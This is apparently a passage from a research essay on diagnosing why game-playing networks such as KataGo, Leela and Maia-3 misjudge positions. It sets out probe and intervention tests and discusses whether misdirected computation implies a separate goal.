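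In the gift attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture, and a dead group of the attacker's comes back to life. KataGo's input marks moves that this rule forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after the attacker has taken the two stones, so the network has to predict this before giving them up. The mistake therefore doesn't show that the network failed to use information in its input. A failed prediction can't fully explain the mistake either, because the gift wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule.

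Games against human players suggest that KataGo sometimes detects the danger when it runs a retrained network. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with a ring attack that took him more than 20 attempts to learn. Near the end, KataGo avoided a connection that would have killed its whole ring, apparently because its search had found that the move was fatal. It then had one last chance to save the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but played elsewhere. In another game, at 4,096 visits, it gave its ring an eye at move 142 while there were still points to gain elsewhere, but still let Pelrine surround the ring. Both games used search, so they don't show whether the network itself detected the danger.

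### What a partial repair shows

A successful repair shows that a network of this design can evaluate those rings correctly, but not that the original network already contained the necessary information, because training may have added it. Ring positions were rare in KataGo's retraining, but they were present for the last 973 million training steps of the 60-block network from May 2023, or about 13% of its training.

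Whether the repair also works on new rings is more informative. If the original network had counted the liberties of every ring correctly and only failed to use the count, teaching the later layers to use it should have fixed the network's play on new rings too. Slightly different rings kept succeeding against it, which fits better with a network that learned a list of special cases.

This evidence is suggestive at best, however, because the later layers might have learned to use a correct count only on familiar rings. Attackers also search for positions where a defence fails, so a 56% win rate for an attacker doesn't mean the network misjudges 56% of unfamiliar rings.

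A better test would retrain only the last two blocks of the original network on rings of a few shapes, then measure how well it judges rings of other shapes. Those two blocks contain four convolutions, which are too few to count the liberties of a long ring from scratch. If the retrained network judged the new shapes correctly, the earlier blocks must already have supplied most of what it needed. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because two blocks might also be too few to use a correct count.

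### From evidence to diagnosis

The table below combines these tests with the earlier probes and interventions. Each row applies only when the right answer is certain and the network gets it wrong without search.

| Evidence on the misjudged positions | Diagnosis it supports |
|---|---|
| No probe beats the baselines, but similar probes succeed where the network judges correctly | Capability limit |
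| The needed result begins to form but is never completed | Capability limit |
| A probe trained on ordinary positions reads a definite wrong value, and patching in the true value corrects the output | Faulty algorithm |
| A probe trained on ordinary positions reads the true value, later layers respond to it elsewhere, and a simple push restores the right move | Misdirected computation |
| Only a probe trained on this kind of position reads the true value, and no intervention shows that later layers use it | Undecided |
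| The search used in training prefers the same wrong move | Faulty training target, possibly alongside one of the others |

For the three main cases, the evidence so far is as follows:

| | KataGo's rings | Leela's lost puzzles | Sokoban plans on large boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed result | No published liberty probe | Right move leads in an earlier layer | Plan remains unfinished |
| Intervention | None reported | One fixed push recovers 71.7% | Stronger plan signal solves some larger levels |
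| Further training | Repairs familiar rings, but not all new ones | None reported | None reported |
| Diagnosis | Undecided | Misdirected computation in many puzzles | Capability limit |

A faulty algorithm is a reasonable guess for the rings, since it would explain why closing the ring matters and why repairs don't carry over well. It remains a guess because nobody has yet read a wrong count from the activations.

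The diagnosis of the lost puzzles is much better supported, most strongly for those where cutting the look-ahead connection stops the earlier layer from ranking the right move first.

The Sokoban result shows that a successful intervention isn't enough to diagnose a failure. Multiplying some weights by 1.2 in Sokoban and the push in chess can both restore the right output without adding information about the particular level or puzzle. The cases differ because Leela's network had already ranked the winning move first before the intervention, while the Sokoban network had computed only two unconnected parts of a path. One could also call the fading plan a faulty algorithm, since the same method works on the smaller boards used in training.

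### A network told to play at a lower level

Researchers could validate these tests on a network whose failure has a known cause. A chess network that can be instructed to play worse might be suitable. If it still found the best move before choosing a weaker one, researchers could check whether the tests detect this.

Maia-3 is a chess network that learned to imitate human players of different strengths. It takes an Elo rating as an input, which sets the mix of two learned lists of numbers, one for weak play and one for strong play. The weak list makes up 86% of the mix at a rating of 700 and 50% at 2500. The network's weights are the same at every rating.

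Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this setting to study where in the network a move gets its support. He removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and recorded how much the move's score changed before the network converted it into a probability. He then averaged the layer numbers of the heads, giving more weight to heads with larger effects:

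average depth = sum of (layer × effect) / sum of effects

Suppose a head in layer 2 has an effect of 3 and a head in layer 6 has an effect of 1. The average depth, weighted by effect, is (6 + 6) / 4 = 3. If the deeper head's effect rises to 3, the average becomes (6 + 18) / 6 = 4, although the shallower head contributes as much as before.

Similarly, in Maia-3, the average depth for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once rose by 0.88 layers between the lowest and highest ratings, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 layers for the same kind of attack by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while two deeper heads reached four to eight times their initial effect on the knight moves.

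Greater confidence in good moves doesn't explain the shift. Support for blunders also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper as the rating rose, even though the network gave the blunders less and less probability.

These results suggest that at a low rating the network leaves out some of the deeper computation, which would be closer to a temporary capability limit than to misdirected computation. But a head can have a small effect because it computes less or because later layers respond to it less. Litman also measured the main results for these attacks on positions where the network prefers the attacking move at every rating, so they exclude the failures a diagnosis would have to explain.

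The study therefore doesn't provide the known case, but the same network could. Researchers could collect positions where Maia-3 plays the knight attack at a rating of 2500 but misses it at 700, then train a probe for the attack at several ratings and test it on the misses. If the attack is decodable at 700, they could check whether patching only the last layers from the 2500 run restores the move. If it isn't, they could patch the deeper heads and check whether the attack then appears.

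Even a clear result on Maia-3 would apply only partly to Leela and KataGo, because Maia-3 is trained to predict what a person of a given strength would play. If a weak player would miss the attack, Maia-3's correct output is a move that misses it too.

### Why misdirected computation does not show a different goal

A network can find a winning move and play another without having a goal besides winning. In Leela's case, a habit of protecting the king can produce the same moves as a separate goal of safety would. Training can strengthen this habit because protecting the king usually helps to win ordinary games. Removing the last layer, where much of the override happens, makes Leela's network far weaker in complete games.

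The value head's higher rating for the right move also doesn't show that Leela's network detects a win and still rejects it, because the value head gives that rating only after the move is on the board. The full engine does compare the resulting positions when it searches, and with enough visits it nearly always plays the right move. An engine that favored safe moves over winning ones should still play the safe move after its search had found the win.

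To find evidence of another goal, researchers would need positions where the habit and the supposed goal lead to different moves. For example, if the only way to keep the king safe for the next twenty moves is a queen sacrifice that throws away a win, an engine that aimed to keep its king safe would play the sacrifice, while one with a habit of quiet moves would play a quiet move. An engine with the king-safety goal should also find other unusual ways to protect the king in new positions, and should get better at this with more search.

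Researchers could strengthen the case by finding an estimate of the king's long-term safety in the activations and showing that changing it redirects the engine's whole plan, even when the value head's estimate of winning stays the same. The steering experiments are weaker evidence because they only change how much the network favours moves with certain immediate effects.

The claim that KataGo has a different goal is even harder to support in the case of its rings. KataGo typically predicts a win while the attacker surrounds its group, so its moves are consistent with trying to win but misjudging the position.
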